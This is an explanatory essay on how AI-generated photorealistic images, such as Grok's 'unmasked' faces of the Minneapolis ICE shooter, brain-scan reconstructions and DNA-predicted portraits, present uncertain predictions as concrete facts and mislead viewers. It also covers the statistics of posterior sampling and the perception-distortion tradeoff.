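# How rendering uncertain predictions as concrete images misleads users

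## What a picture adds to a prediction

Artificial intelligence can now produce a realistic picture of a face from weak evidence, such as a trace of DNA, a witness's memory, or a photograph in which a mask or blur hides most of the important detail. Similar systems use brain scans to draw what a person was looking at. The output is a prediction, like a weather forecast, but it looks like a photograph, and people habitually treat photographs as records. Psychologists, forensic scientists and chart designers have each partly studied whether such pictures lead people to believe more than the evidence supports.

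On January 7, 2026, an officer of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Nicole Good, 37, in her car in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the shooting, but the officer wore a mask throughout their footage, and officials did not name him. Within hours, people on X were uploading stills from the videos and asking Grok, the site's chatbot, to uncover his face. One typed "Hey @grok remove this person's face mask", according to RTÉ's *AI deepfakes of Minnesota shooter and victim appear online*, and Grok produced a crisp image of a bare-faced man. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, described other versions, some in which the man smiled and some in which he held his phone with both hands.

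Claude Taylor, who runs a political action committee opposed to Donald Trump, posted the images with the words "We need his name" and drew more than 1.3 million views. A Facebook post asked readers to identify the man and call the Minneapolis police. By late that evening, users had attached the name Steve Grove to the face. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, reproduced a Facebook post that combined the name with a generated face and urged readers to demand that the county prosecute him.

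The Minnesota Star Tribune reported the next day that the agent was in fact Jonathan Ross. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) found that people had meanwhile turned their anger on at least two men with no link to the shooting. Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, woke to a Facebook page full of accusations. He told a local paper that he did not work for ICE, was not in Minnesota and had "20 inches of hair on my head". Meta removed his personal account and quickly turned down his appeal. The other man, Steve Grove, is the publisher of the Star Tribune. Strangers posted that they would find his address, and *False Identification of ICE Shooter as “Steve Grove” Targets Unrelated Individuals* (Hillis, 2026) described users accusing his newspaper of a cover-up even after reporters had identified the real agent.

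Nobody has established where the name came from. Renée DiResta, a disinformation researcher, told the publisher that users had probably run the invented face through a reverse image search, which returned the wrong man. Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026) also described what looked like false hits from facial recognition, but added that the rumour may have begun with the publisher's name. The gun-shop owner does look like the man in the generated images, which fits the search explanation. If that explanation is right, Grok filled in the hidden half of a face with plausible features, a search engine matched those features to a stranger, and users accused him.

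Four months earlier, people in Utah had made the opposite mistake. A gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on September 10, 2025, and the next day the FBI released grainy stills of a "person of interest" in a cap and sunglasses. Users again asked Grok to sharpen the images. The Washington County Sheriff's Office reposted one result, with Grok's watermark still on it, as a "much clearer image of the suspect". FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect* pointed out that the man in it wore a watch that appears in none of the FBI's pictures. More than a thousand people shared the post. The office later added a note that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced, but declined to take it down.

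Then police arrested a 22-year-old man, and users set the generated face beside his mugshot. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* quoted a TikTok user who compared the mouths, chins and noses and concluded that these were "two different people". The faces differed because Grok had invented one of them. DW's *Fact check* (2025) traced the supposed differences in ears, mouth and facial structure to the generated image. The invented face in Utah led many people to conclude that the FBI was holding the wrong man, although he was the man in its own photographs. The one in Minneapolis had led people to men who had nothing to do with the crime.

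### What the video contained and what Grok supplied

*Evidence* means the information from which a system makes a picture. For the Minneapolis agent, it was a few seconds of video showing his build, his clothes and the upper part of his face. That footage alone was enough for Goldin (2026), in *FACT FOCUS*, to rule out a man with a Nazi tattoo on his neck, whom another rumour had identified as the agent. The agent had no tattoo behind his right ear, and his earlobe had a different shape.

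The same footage is consistent with many different noses, mouths and jaws beneath the mask, some more probable than others. The *posterior distribution* gives the probability of each possible appearance, given the evidence. *Rendering* turns such a prediction into one specific picture.

A rendering contains *supported detail*, meaning features that the evidence makes probable, and *invented detail*, which the model fills in from its training data or defaults. A detail can be supported even if no camera recorded it. If a model has learned that men with dark eyebrows mostly have dark beards, then a dark beard on a masked man with dark eyebrows is supported, but the exact curve of his lip is invented. A supported detail can still be wrong, since the man may have shaved off his beard, and an invented chin can be right by luck.

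Rendering can also destroy detail that the source shows. In July 2026 people circulated a sharpened image of two ICE officers at a shooting in Biddeford, Maine. Thompson noticed, in a second *Fact Check* (2026), that a forearm tattoo visible in the blurry video was missing from the sharpened image. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* examined another sharpened still, which kept the general shapes of the scene but turned the sole of a man's boot into something like a jagged rock. Viewers can check the boot against the video, but they could not check the agent's mouth.

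*AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) repeats the Minneapolis experiment under controlled conditions, measuring most directly how far such renderings fall from the truth. Cooper and Farid removed the lower half of 400 face photographs and had ChatGPT and Gemini complete them, with Grok completing 80. They then compared each completed face with the original using ArcFace, a face-recognition program that scores the similarity of two faces from −1 to 1. Two different photographs of the same person averaged 0.71, and photographs of two different people of the same race and gender averaged 0.04. The completed faces averaged 0.52 for Gemini, 0.51 for Grok and 0.34 for ChatGPT. These scores may overstate the systems' accuracy, because each completed face shared its pose and lighting with the original, but cutting off half a face is also a harsher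 test than covering it with a mask. Cooper and Farid therefore also had ChatGPT and Gemini remove the masks from press photographs of 91 US senators and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. The averages were 0.41 for ChatGPT and 0.37 for Gemini.

An unmasked face therefore resembles its owner much more than a stranger does. Gizmodo was too harsh in saying that such an image is about as useful as a random photo from the internet. The study did not separately score the half of the face that the mask left visible, so it is unclear how much of the resemblance comes from that half.

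The resemblance is too weak to identify someone, though. If an investigator sets the face-recognition program to accept one false match in every hundred comparisons, the unmasked senators fail to match their own portraits only 8.1 percent of the time, but a search through a million people would return about 10,000 wrong names. At one false match in a million, the failure rate rises to 52.3 percent, compared with 0.0049 percent for ordinary pairs of photographs of the same person.

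Cooper and Farid also asked ChatGPT to unmask one senator 100 times. It produced different faces, whose similarity to the senator's real face ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. A user who asks once sees only one face, with no sign that another attempt could produce a different one.

Gemini's hundred attempts at the same senator varied less, from 0.21 to 0.36, and were on average further from the truth. That result helps show the difference between precision and accuracy, which people often use interchangeably. *Precision* is how far a picture narrows the possibilities, and *accuracy* is whether the truth is still among those left. "A white man, probably between 30 and 50" is imprecise and may well be accurate. A single sharp face is about as precise as a prediction can get because it excludes nearly everyone. If the prediction is of a masked man's face, it almost certainly excludes him too. *Photorealism*,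 or how much a picture looks like a photograph, has no bearing on either precision or accuracy. *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025), a study of AI restoration for forensic images, concluded that better image quality to the human eye does not guarantee better identification.

### Why a portrait cannot hedge

Suppose a witness says that a man probably had brown eyes. A portrait painter who paints them brown leaves out the "probably". The painter could hide the eyes with sunglasses or deep shadow, but that conveys that the colour is unknown, which leaves out the witness's information that brown is likely. An ordinary picture has no way to show that a colour is only probable.

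Stenning and Oberlander (1995), in *A Cognitive Theory of Graphical and Linguistic Reasoning*, argued that graphical representations limit abstraction, because a diagram has to specify details that a sentence can leave open. They regarded this as a strength, since readers reason more easily with fewer interpretations to keep in mind. Their examples were things like the circles that logicians draw to represent "all A are B", where the person drawing knows the facts and wants to show what follows from them. The limit becomes a weakness when the message is that several possibilities remain open, as with a man in a mask.

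The loss matters because of *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often the statement proves right. A forensic artist who says "brown eyes, 70 percent" about a hundred people is well calibrated if about seventy of them turn out to have brown eyes. If she only paints the eyes brown, viewers can't tell how confident she was, so they can't check her calibration.

The problem grows with the number of features a picture shows. Suppose the evidence makes each of five facial features 70 percent probable, independently of the others. A written description can list all five with a hedge on each, and every item will be fair. A portrait that shows all five in their most likely form has about a 17 percent chance (0.7⁵) of getting the whole combination right, so it is probably wrong in at least one feature even though each is likely. The calculation is more complicated for a real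 face, which has far more than five features that are not independent, but a picture always commits its maker to the whole combination.

### Three ways to be wrong about a generated face

People who saw the Minneapolis face could go wrong in different ways, and the remedies differ.

Some people took the generated image for a photograph. Duke (2026), in *Fact Check*, recorded a post on X that presented the generated man as the agent himself and asked whether anyone had seen him. This mistake is easy to make. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants told real portraits from generated ones only slightly better than chance, and repeated sessions helped little, although the sample probably leaned towards people who knew AI well. Most people also overestimate this ability, according to ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026),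 which reports on a test of 125 people, 36 of them with exceptional face-recognition ability.

Deliberate deception differs because it requires someone who knows the picture is false and wants others to believe it. *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) tested how well commercial image generators serve that purpose. Participants who didn't know how the images were made gave high credibility scores to those GPT-Image-2 had produced to illustrate false claims. In the study's words, a generator gives a falsehood the "appearance of evidence".

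A person can know that a system generated a face, understand that the face is a prediction, and still believe it too firmly. Psychologists call a general form of this the deterministic construal error, or *deterministic reading*, which means taking a display of an uncertain quantity as a statement of one definite fact. Duke found a second post with a version of the same face, and its caption made the source clear: "I asked Grok to remove his mask. This is what they came up with." The wording still invites over-belief, because removing a mask uncovers a face that is already there, and Grok had generated this one.

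A perfect detector of AI images would end the first error and expose much of the second. It would not reduce over-belief, because the viewer already knows how the picture was made. A detective with a portrait that a company has drawn from DNA knows this, as does anyone looking at a police sketch. Any trouble with these pictures comes from how much the viewer reads into them.

The two news stories involve both errors. The people who compared the Utah mugshot with what they thought was an FBI photograph had made the first mistake, and so, by his own account, had Claude Taylor, who said he deleted his post once he "learned it was AI" (the post remained visible). But several X users in Utah had themselves asked Grok for a sharper image to compare faces. If DiResta is right about Minneapolis, people there asked a chatbot for a face, then ran it through a search engine to find out whose it was.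 Those users knew a chatbot had made the picture and still treated it as a lead.

### The argument

The case against rendering uncertain predictions as single, realistic images comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The evidence fits many appearances.
2. The system shows one of them, with details that the evidence does not contain.
3. Viewers take those details as known.
4. Warnings do not undo this.

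Therefore the picture misleads, even when everyone who looks at it knows that it is a prediction.

All four have to hold. The first two concern evidence and machines, and the other two concern people. Each could be true for some kinds of picture and false for others.

Premise 1 would be false if the evidence left only one possible face, or a few that nobody could tell apart. This is a serious possibility for some damaged photographs. *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) reports that sharpening degraded face images with a generative model raised recognition accuracy by 55.4 percentage points, with especially good recovery from blur. A blurred photograph still shows the whole face, and its pixels may hold enough information to identify the person once software has put them into usable form. A mask completely removes the information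 about the part of the face it covers. Cooper and Farid say the difficulty lies "in the nature of the problem" and not in the power of the model, and they call an unmasked image "at best a good guess".

Premise 2 describes what image generators do when someone asks for a face. The ICE officer's missing tattoo and the Utah suspect's extra watch are small, checkable examples. The premise would be false for a system that showed the whole range of faces or left blank whatever it could not support, and nothing in the technology rules out such a system. A generator's mathematics explains why it produces one face rather than another.

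To refute premise 3, an experiment would have to show that people who see a sharp picture are no surer of its details than people who read the same prediction in words. There is reason to expect the opposite. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners infer more than a speaker's words state, because they assume that a cooperative speaker mentions things for a reason. Oberlander's *Grice for graphics* applied this idea to network diagrams, whose readers also draw conclusions from features of the layout. The idea extends naturally to faces. A person who draws a scar on a suspect's cheek normally does so because somebody saw a scar, and viewers make the same assumption about a scar in a generated face, even though it may appear there without anyone having seen one. This argument is based on how people communicate with each other, not on measurements of what viewers of generated faces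 believe.

Premise 4 would be false if a caption brought viewers' confidence back down to what the evidence warrants. Taylor's case is weak evidence that captions help, since learning what the picture was at least changed his mind about posting it. The sheriff's note in Utah is a poor test because it warned that the enhancement might distort the glasses and the design on the shirt and make the skin look waxy, but not that the man might look nothing like the picture.

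Neither news story can settle the two premises about people, because fact-checkers write about the posts that people believed. Users who recognized the Grok face as a guess and scrolled on left no record of having done so, and they may have accounted for most of the more than one million views.

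## How a generator picks one image out of many

The first two premises are that the evidence fits many appearances, and that the system shows one of them with details the evidence does not contain. The way image generators work explains both, and basic probability shows how large the resulting errors are.

Write y for the evidence, x for a possible image and p(x|y) for the posterior distribution. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, makes it proportional to a product:

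p(x|y) ∝ p(y|x) × p(x)

The term p(y|x) measures how likely a man with a given face would be to appear as he does in the video. The term p(x), called the *prior*, measures how common such a face is, and a generator learns it from its training photographs. When a mask completely hides the mouth, p(y|x) is the same for every mouth, because all of them fit the video equally well. The choice of mouth then depends only on the prior, which reflects which mouths go with which eyes and foreheads in the training photographs.

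Most current image generators are diffusion models or close relatives. To train one, engineers mix photographs with random noise, and a neural network learns to undo the damage. To make a picture, the software starts from pure noise:

1. It converts the evidence, such as a cropped photograph and a typed request, into a list of numbers called the condition.
2. It fills a grid with random numbers, which would look like television static on a screen.
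3. The network uses the grid and the condition to estimate how to change each number so that the grid looks slightly more like a photograph that fits the condition.
4. The software makes that change and repeats step 3, about four times in the fastest models and several dozen times in others.
5. It converts the finished grid into an image.

In the simplest version, only step 2 is random. The same static and the same request produce the same face, and new static produces a different one. Some systems build a picture piece by piece instead, but they also make random choices, which is why Cooper and Farid could have ChatGPT unmask one senator a hundred times and get different faces. The finished image doesn't show which parts came from the condition and which from the static.

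### The mean, the most probable face and a random draw

A system that has to turn a posterior distribution into one picture has three obvious choices. It can show the *posterior mean*, the average of all possible images weighted by probability. It can show the *most probable image*. Or it can show a *posterior sample*, one image drawn at random according to the distribution, so that a face with a 2 percent probability comes up 2 percent of the time. A perfectly trained diffusion model produces posterior samples.

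Suppose the evidence about a man's nose leaves a bell-shaped range of possible widths, centred on 36 mm with a standard deviation of 3 mm. The posterior mean and the most probable width are both 36 mm, with a root-mean-square error of 3 mm. A posterior sample might be 33 mm on one run and 38 mm on the next. The sample and the true width vary independently around 36 mm, each with a variance of 9 mm², so their difference has a variance of 18 mm² and the sample's root-mean-square error is about 4.2 mm.

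Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that a posterior sample has exactly twice the expected squared error of the posterior mean. This holds for any kind of image and any kind of damage, whether or not the distribution is a bell curve.

Faces also have features that are either present or absent, such as a moustache or a cleft chin. Suppose there are twenty such features, independent of each other, and the evidence makes one answer 70 percent likely for each. The most probable face combines the likelier answer for each feature. On average it gets 14 right, and the chance that all twenty are right is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08 percent.

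A posterior sample does worse. It matches the truth on a feature when both have the likely form (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both have the unlikely one (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). It therefore matches on 58 percent of features on average, or 11.6 out of twenty, and its chance of matching on all of them is about one in 54,000. If presence counts as 1 and absence as 0, the posterior mean has a value of 0.7 for the moustache, so it is not a possible face. The mean's expected squared error is 0.21 per feature and the sample's is 0.42, twice as large, as with the nose.

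The most probable face is a strange one to show, because only about one in 1,250 of the people who fit the evidence has all twenty features in their likely form. There are 38,760 faces with exactly six unlikely features. Each is about 160 times less probable than the most probable face, but together they account for 19 percent of the people who fit the evidence.

Blau and Michaeli showed an extreme case using images of handwritten digits. They mixed 54,000 digits with 5,400 blank squares, drew a hundred images at random, added noise and computed the most probable original for each. As the noise grew, the most probable original was more and more often a blank square, although ten out of eleven images in the collection contained a digit. The blanks are all identical, so before the noisy image is considered, a blank has a probability of one in eleven, while each digit image has a probability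 of one in 59,400.

### What realism costs

Generators draw images at random because the mean, although it errs least, does not look real. Blau and Michaeli proved that this conflict between low error and realism is general. They judged an image-restoration algorithm on two quantities. *Distortion* is the average dissimilarity between the algorithm's output and the true image, by any chosen measure. *Perceptual quality* is how closely the outputs, as a collection, match the collection of real images. If a pile is half real images and half outputs, the best possible judge sorts them correctly with probability ½ + ½d, where d is a distance between the two collections that runs from 0 (identical, so the judge can only guess) to 1 (no overlap).

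The *perception-distortion tradeoff* is the theorem that the best realism an algorithm can attain stays the same or gets worse as the permitted distortion shrinks. The theorem holds for every measure of distortion, provided that the evidence does not determine the image and the algorithm works from the evidence alone. If the measure of realism is convex, as the common ones are, the tradeoff is most severe at the two extremes, so an algorithm that is already very realistic must accept much more distortion to become slightly more realistic.

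Part of this follows from the definitions, since relaxing a limit can never make the best result worse. The definitions still allow a flat curve, which would mean no conflict. Blau and Michaeli showed that the curve is not flat in general, because if one algorithm has strictly the lowest distortion, an arbitrarily small change to the images or the damage can make its outputs differ from real images.

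They also compared 16 programs that enlarge small photographs fourfold. None was among both the most accurate and the most realistic, and the most realistic had root-mean-square errors nearly 1.4 times those of the most accurate, close to the square root of two. The theorem covers averages over many images, so a particular realistic picture may still be right. Realism also doesn't guarantee any accuracy, since a program that ignored the evidence and returned a random photograph would still produce perfectly realistic images.

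Perfect realism requires at most twice the lowest achievable squared error, and often less. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) found that other methods can often achieve lower squared error than posterior sampling with no loss of realism. *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (2024) applied this in a restoration method that computes the posterior mean, then shifts it just enough to make the outputs as a whole match real images.

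Suppose that nose widths in a population of men have a standard deviation of 5 mm, and that evidence about each man's nose reduces the uncertainty to 3 mm. The posterior means then have a standard deviation of only 4 mm (since 3² + 4² = 5²), so a crowd of averaged noses is too uniform. Multiplying each mean's distance from the population average by 1.25 restores the 5 mm spread and raises the error only from 3 mm to about 3.2 mm. *Deep Optimal Transport* (2023) gives a similar two-dimensional example, in which the shifted estimate was nearly as accurate as the mean and nearly as realistic as a posterior sample.

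When the evidence fixes one part of an image exactly and carries no information about the rest, no perfectly realistic method can do better than posterior sampling. A masked face comes close to this case, although some features are related, such as eyebrows and beards.

In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) proved a less favorable result about how widely an algorithm's errors scatter. They measured scatter by *entropy power*, a quantity from information theory that equals the variance when the distribution is a bell curve. The *inherent uncertainty* of a problem is the entropy power of the true image given the evidence, which is 9 mm² for the nose. As an algorithm's images become more realistic, the smallest possible scatter of its errors rises from the inherent uncertainty to at least twice that. For bell curves the minimum is exactly twice the inherent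 uncertainty, which again gives the nose an error variance of 18 mm².

Perfect realism therefore at most doubles the error in Blau and Michaeli's theorem and at least doubles it in Cohen and colleagues' theorem. The theorems measure different kinds of error and define realism differently. Blau and Michaeli compared all outputs with all real images, and the stretched nose estimates pass that comparison. Cohen and colleagues compared the outputs for each piece of evidence with the real images that fit the same evidence. The stretched estimates fail that comparison because they give a single width for each piece of evidence, while real men who fit that evidence have noses of many widths. Only posterior sampling passes perfectly. *High-Perceptual Quality JPEG Decoding via Posterior Sampling* (2022) cites a similar result, that posterior sampling is the only method that is both perfectly realistic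 and always consistent with the evidence, although trained networks only approximate it.

Like the tradeoff, the theorem assumes that information has been lost and that the algorithm has only the evidence to go on. Cohen and colleagues proved the exact bounds for one family of realism measures and conjectured that similar bounds hold for others. In their experiments on enlarging photographs and filling in missing regions, no algorithm was both highly realistic and low in scatter, which fits the theory. The experiments are weaker than the proof because nobody can reliably compute entropy for whole images, so the team used an upper bound instead. "Uncertainty" in the theorem means the scatter of errors, not how sure a viewer feels. The theorem implies that better training cannot solve the problem, because even a flawless generator draws its invented detail at random.

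### Why averaging does not make a face honest

A system could try to avoid arbitrary detail by showing the average of all the possible faces. Averaging whole photographs blurs the picture wherever the possible photographs differ, which gives viewers a rough warning of uncertainty. Near the edge of a jaw, for example, some of the possible photographs show skin and others show the wall behind, so the average is a colour that appears in neither. Blau and Michaeli's averaged digits turned into smears in the same way.

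Face software often aligns photographs before averaging them. It moves the corners of the eyes, the nostrils and the lips in each photograph to their average positions, then averages the colours. Because the edges line up, they stay sharp. The average of a 33 mm nose and a 39 mm nose is an ordinary 36 mm nose, and the jaw, the brow and the distance between the eyes also average to ordinary sizes. The result is a face that could belong to somebody, with unusually smooth skin because spots and wrinkles average away. Averaging a face generator's internal coordinates instead of its pixels has a similar effect. None of these pictures shows that the nose might be 3 mm wider or narrower.

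Such a face will probably also resemble a particular real person. Suchow and Gürkan (2023), in *Coincidental Generation*, argued that every realistic synthetic face does. According to the studies they relied on, people seem to tell faces apart along only about 7 to 12 dimensions. If N faces are spread evenly through a D-dimensional space, the distance from any point to the nearest face is roughly (1/N)^(1/D). With 7.8 billion living people and ten dimensions, that is about a tenth of the width of the space. With 500 dimensions, it would be nearly the full width, so nobody would have a lookalike.

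This is a statistical argument, and real faces are not spread evenly. But an average face is in the middle of the range, where faces are probably most crowded, so it should remind viewers of more people than an unusual face would. A smeared image reminds few viewers of someone they know, but an average of aligned faces easily could.

### Why generators show less variety than the evidence allows

A perfect posterior sampler produces each feature as often as the evidence makes it likely. If a moustache is 70 percent likely, about 70 percent of the faces will have one, so a user could estimate that probability by generating a hundred faces and counting the moustaches. Commercial generators don't match these probabilities because several steps in building and running them narrow the range of images they produce.

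*Guidance* is a setting that makes pictures follow the request more closely. At each step the network estimates the next change once with the request and once without it, and the software exaggerates the difference. In the idealised case, this makes likely features more likely. If guidance squared the odds of each feature, 70 percent would become about 84 percent. In the twenty-feature example, a random draw would then get about 12.8 features right instead of 11.6. Guidance can therefore make a single picture more accurate, but each likely feature would now appear in about 84 of a hundred pictures, although the evidence supports only 70 percent confidence.

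*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) gave image generators plain requests such as "a table in a living room" and scored how evenly the results covered options such as wood, glass and metal, with 1 meaning perfect balance. Raising the guidance setting on one model from 2 to 7.5 lowered its score from 0.839 to 0.802. Larger models also scored lower, from 0.815 for one with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.785 for one with 12 billion. These drops are modest, and a balanced set of images is not necessarily accurate, since a generator that matched reality would draw mostly wooden tables if most tables are wooden.

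The defaults behind these scores come largely from the training pictures. Teotia and colleagues could inspect the training set of one model, and the imbalances in its outputs correlated at 0.85 with those in its training images. However, the model drew perched birds unless someone asked for something else, even though birds in flight were fairly common in the training photographs.

Preference training narrows the output further. Developers train a *reward model* to predict which pictures people like, then adjust the generator so that its images score highly. According to *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), the ideal result of this training makes an image's new probability proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the image's reward and β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the original model. If two faces were equally common and one scores 0.1 higher, that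 face becomes 2.7 times as common as the other at β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as common at β = 0.01. As β approaches zero, the probability of generating anything but the top-scoring image also approaches zero.

In practice the effect depends on the reward. Chen, Hu and colleagues trained the image model FLUX.1 with several methods in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and gave each version 800 requests for differing people. They scored how alike the faces were, so lower numbers mean more variety. The original model scored 0.280. Two common training methods raised this to 0.348 and 0.391 and produced nearly identical faces for requests that called for different ones, while a third left variety slightly higher than before. When the team added a second reward for matching the request, those two methods scored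 0.252 and 0.276, no worse than the original, although their range of artistic styles still shrank. Chen and colleagues were promoting their own remedy, which did best on their test. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found a similar loss with a different technique, with variety shrinking as training went on.

Guidance pushes a picture towards what the request or the evidence makes likely. Preference training pushes it towards what people find attractive, which is unrelated to how the man behind the mask looks.

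*T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent measurements. Four openly available models generated four pictures per request, starting each one from new random noise, and the study estimated the effective number of different pictures in each set. Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 [klein] gave nearly identical pictures, equivalent to about 1.4 different ones per set, and two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave about 1.6. Human raters gave the ordinary sets average variety scores of 2.4 to 3.9 out of 10. The raters saw each set beside a deliberately varied one and judged variety only in the respect a user had asked for, such as camera angle, which probably lowered the scores.

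Khanuja and colleagues more than doubled the measured variety of the images, without altering the image model, by having a language model write four different versions of each request. The image model could evidently produce the missing pictures, but independent draws rarely included them. This does not restore the posterior distribution, because the language model chooses variations to please the user, not according to how probable they are.

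None of these studies gave a generator evidence about a real person, so they don't show how much narrowing affects a portrait made from DNA or a face with its mask removed. Gemini's hundred versions of one senator varied less than ChatGPT's and were further from the truth on average, as would be expected from a narrowed generator. A cautious user who asks for four faces to see whether they agree may mistake the effect of narrowing for strong evidence. Methods for showing the true spread of possible images also have to account for narrowing.

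### Pictures drawn from brain scans

Researchers who reconstruct what a person saw from a brain scan know what the true picture was, unlike someone trying to reveal a stranger's obscured face. From about 2022 their reconstructions became strikingly realistic, and newspapers described the work as mind-reading. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of that realism came from the brain data.

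StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser are two well-known systems that turn brain scans into images. Both start with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain while a volunteer looks at photographs. A *translator* converts the scan into a list of numbers describing the content of an image, and a pretrained generator draws a picture from those numbers. The developers of both systems used the Natural Scene Dataset, which contains about 30,000 scans from each of eight volunteers.

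On that dataset, the systems largely performed as claimed. Shirakawa and colleagues then tried a second dataset, Deeprecon, whose test pictures belong to different categories from its training pictures. The outputs still looked realistic but matched the originals much less well. Even when the volunteer had looked at a plain geometric shape, the systems produced a realistic scene.

Next they shuffled the readings from each small volume of brain tissue among the test pictures, so that the data no longer had any connection with what the volunteer had seen. They followed the selection procedure from the original StableDiffusionReconstruction study, which generated five images and kept the one most similar to the true picture. The shuffled data still yielded convincing reconstructions. Choosing the best of five requires knowing the true picture, so the selection step supplies information that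 the scan lacks.

The dataset made such hits easier. Its photographs fall into about 40 themes, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis, and the test pictures resemble training pictures in theme and layout. If a system picked a theme at random each time, five tries would include the right theme for about 12 percent of the test pictures, enough to fill a page with successful examples.

Shirakawa and colleagues also tested the translator and the generator separately:

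- They asked whether the translator's output resembled the true picture's description more than that of any of the 8,859 training pictures. For the descriptions that steer these generators, the success rate was nearly zero.
- They removed a whole theme from training and asked the translator to place scans from that theme. Its accuracy was often exactly zero.
- They skipped the brain and gave the generator a perfect description of the true picture. It drew the same kind of scene but not the same picture, so no improvement in scanning could have made it accurate.

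The translator fails because it relies on linear regression, whose prediction is always a weighted sum of the descriptions in the training set. If those descriptions cluster around 40 themes, the predictions stay near those themes whatever the scan contains. Simulations suggested that a translator trained on enough different clusters could place new ones correctly, and the number of clusters it needed grew only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

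A common test had hidden the problem. In *pairwise identification*, a reconstruction succeeds if it is more similar to the true picture than to one other picture from the test set. A system that could only tell two categories apart would still score 75 percent, because it would always be right when the two pictures came from different categories and right half the time when they came from the same one.

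Shirakawa and colleagues concluded that the reconstructions were largely a mixture of classification and hallucination. When a scene resembles the training pictures, the scan does contain its theme, but the generator invents the particular giraffe in the image. They studied two systems and one volunteer from each dataset, and the older method they found more faithful came from their own laboratory.

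They also explained why experts were impressed. Let R be the event that a reconstruction looks realistic and T the event that it is true to what the person saw. Bayes' rule gives

Pr[T|R] = Pr[R|T] × Pr[T] / Pr[R]

When realistic pictures were hard to make, few pictures looked real, so realism was good evidence of truth. Suppose that one reconstruction in ten is faithful and that faithful ones always look real. If unfaithful ones look real 1 percent of the time, a realistic picture has about a 92 percent chance of being faithful. If a modern generator makes unfaithful ones look real 95 percent of the time, that chance falls to about 10 percent, roughly what it was before anyone saw the picture.

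*Phantom Evidence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to generative AI in science more broadly and shows how a better test can make success good evidence of faithfulness again. The test is to match a reconstruction to its own target among a hundred candidates. A faithful reconstruction passes about 90 percent of the time and a spurious one about 1 percent. If one reconstruction in ten is faithful, as before, one that passes has about a 91 percent chance of being faithful.

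The Brain-Diffuser study had never selected its best images in this way, and the StableDiffusionReconstruction team had stopped doing so by the time of the critique. For a later report, the team generated five images and showed three chosen at random. Exaggeration continued in the field. *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025) reanalysed a 2024 study by Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima that reported reconstructing pictures people had only imagined. The reanalysis found that the evidence fell well short of the central claims, and that publicity had presented selected examples as representative.

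Newer decoding research has adopted controls like those Shirakawa and colleagues used. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of work on imagined pictures, recommends running each system on a null signal to measure how much its output depends on the brain, and checking whether the generator can reproduce a picture from its true description. The review explains that as the output depends less on the brain, it approaches the generator's typical image for the category but looks just as polished. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), which describes a decoder, shuffles the decoder's predictions among 200 test pictures, so that none keeps its own, to find the scores expected by chance. It also reports the scores the generator achieves from perfect descriptions, so readers can see how far the brain data raises the scores from chance toward that level.

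*Brain-to-Image Generation* (2026) tests recognising a picture separately from drawing one. It uses electroencephalography, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp and locates it much less precisely than MRI. A small network could use these recordings to rank the picture a person had seen above unrelated ones, even for concepts absent from its training. The study also trained an image generator from scratch on the paired recordings and pictures, without a pretrained model to supply realism, but the resulting generator was not useful.

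## Faces predicted from DNA

Police use *DNA phenotyping*, the prediction of a person's visible traits from their DNA, when a crime-scene sample matches nobody in their databases. Some laboratories supply a list of traits with probabilities. Parabon NanoLabs, a company in Reston, Virginia, has sold finished portraits to police since 2015 under the name Snapshot. Unlike a brain-scan researcher, a detective can't check the image for accuracy, because he is still looking for the person it should resemble.

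### Which traits DNA predicts well

Human genomes are nearly identical, but at millions of positions some people carry one chemical letter and others carry another. These differences are called *variants*. To find the variants that affect eye colour, geneticists compare the DNA of thousands of people whose eye colour they know. They then fit a formula that turns a new person's variants into a probability for each colour.

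IrisPlex, an eye-colour test for forensic laboratories, needs only six genetic variants. One of them accounts for most of the test's predictive power because it regulates a nearby gene that pigment cells rely on. A typical result might be probabilities of 0.89 for blue, 0.08 for brown and 0.03 for intermediate, according to Sessa, Dervišević and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Physical Appearance from Low Template*, and analysts accept a colour only if its probability exceeds 0.7. An extended version, HIrisPlex-S, uses 41 variants and also predicts hair and skin colour.

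In European populations, IrisPlex correctly predicts blue and brown eyes more than 90 percent of the time. Sessa and colleagues put accuracy at 80 to 90 percent or better for red hair and at 75 to 85 percent for blond and brown. *Advancement in Human Face Prediction Using DNA* (Alshehhi, Almarzooqi and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracy for skin colour of 83 to 97 percent with three shades and 72 to 97 percent with five. Susan Walsh, a geneticist at Indiana University Indianapolis whose free tool predicts all three traits, put the accuracy of each prediction at about 80 percent in The Intercept's *How to Build a Human*.

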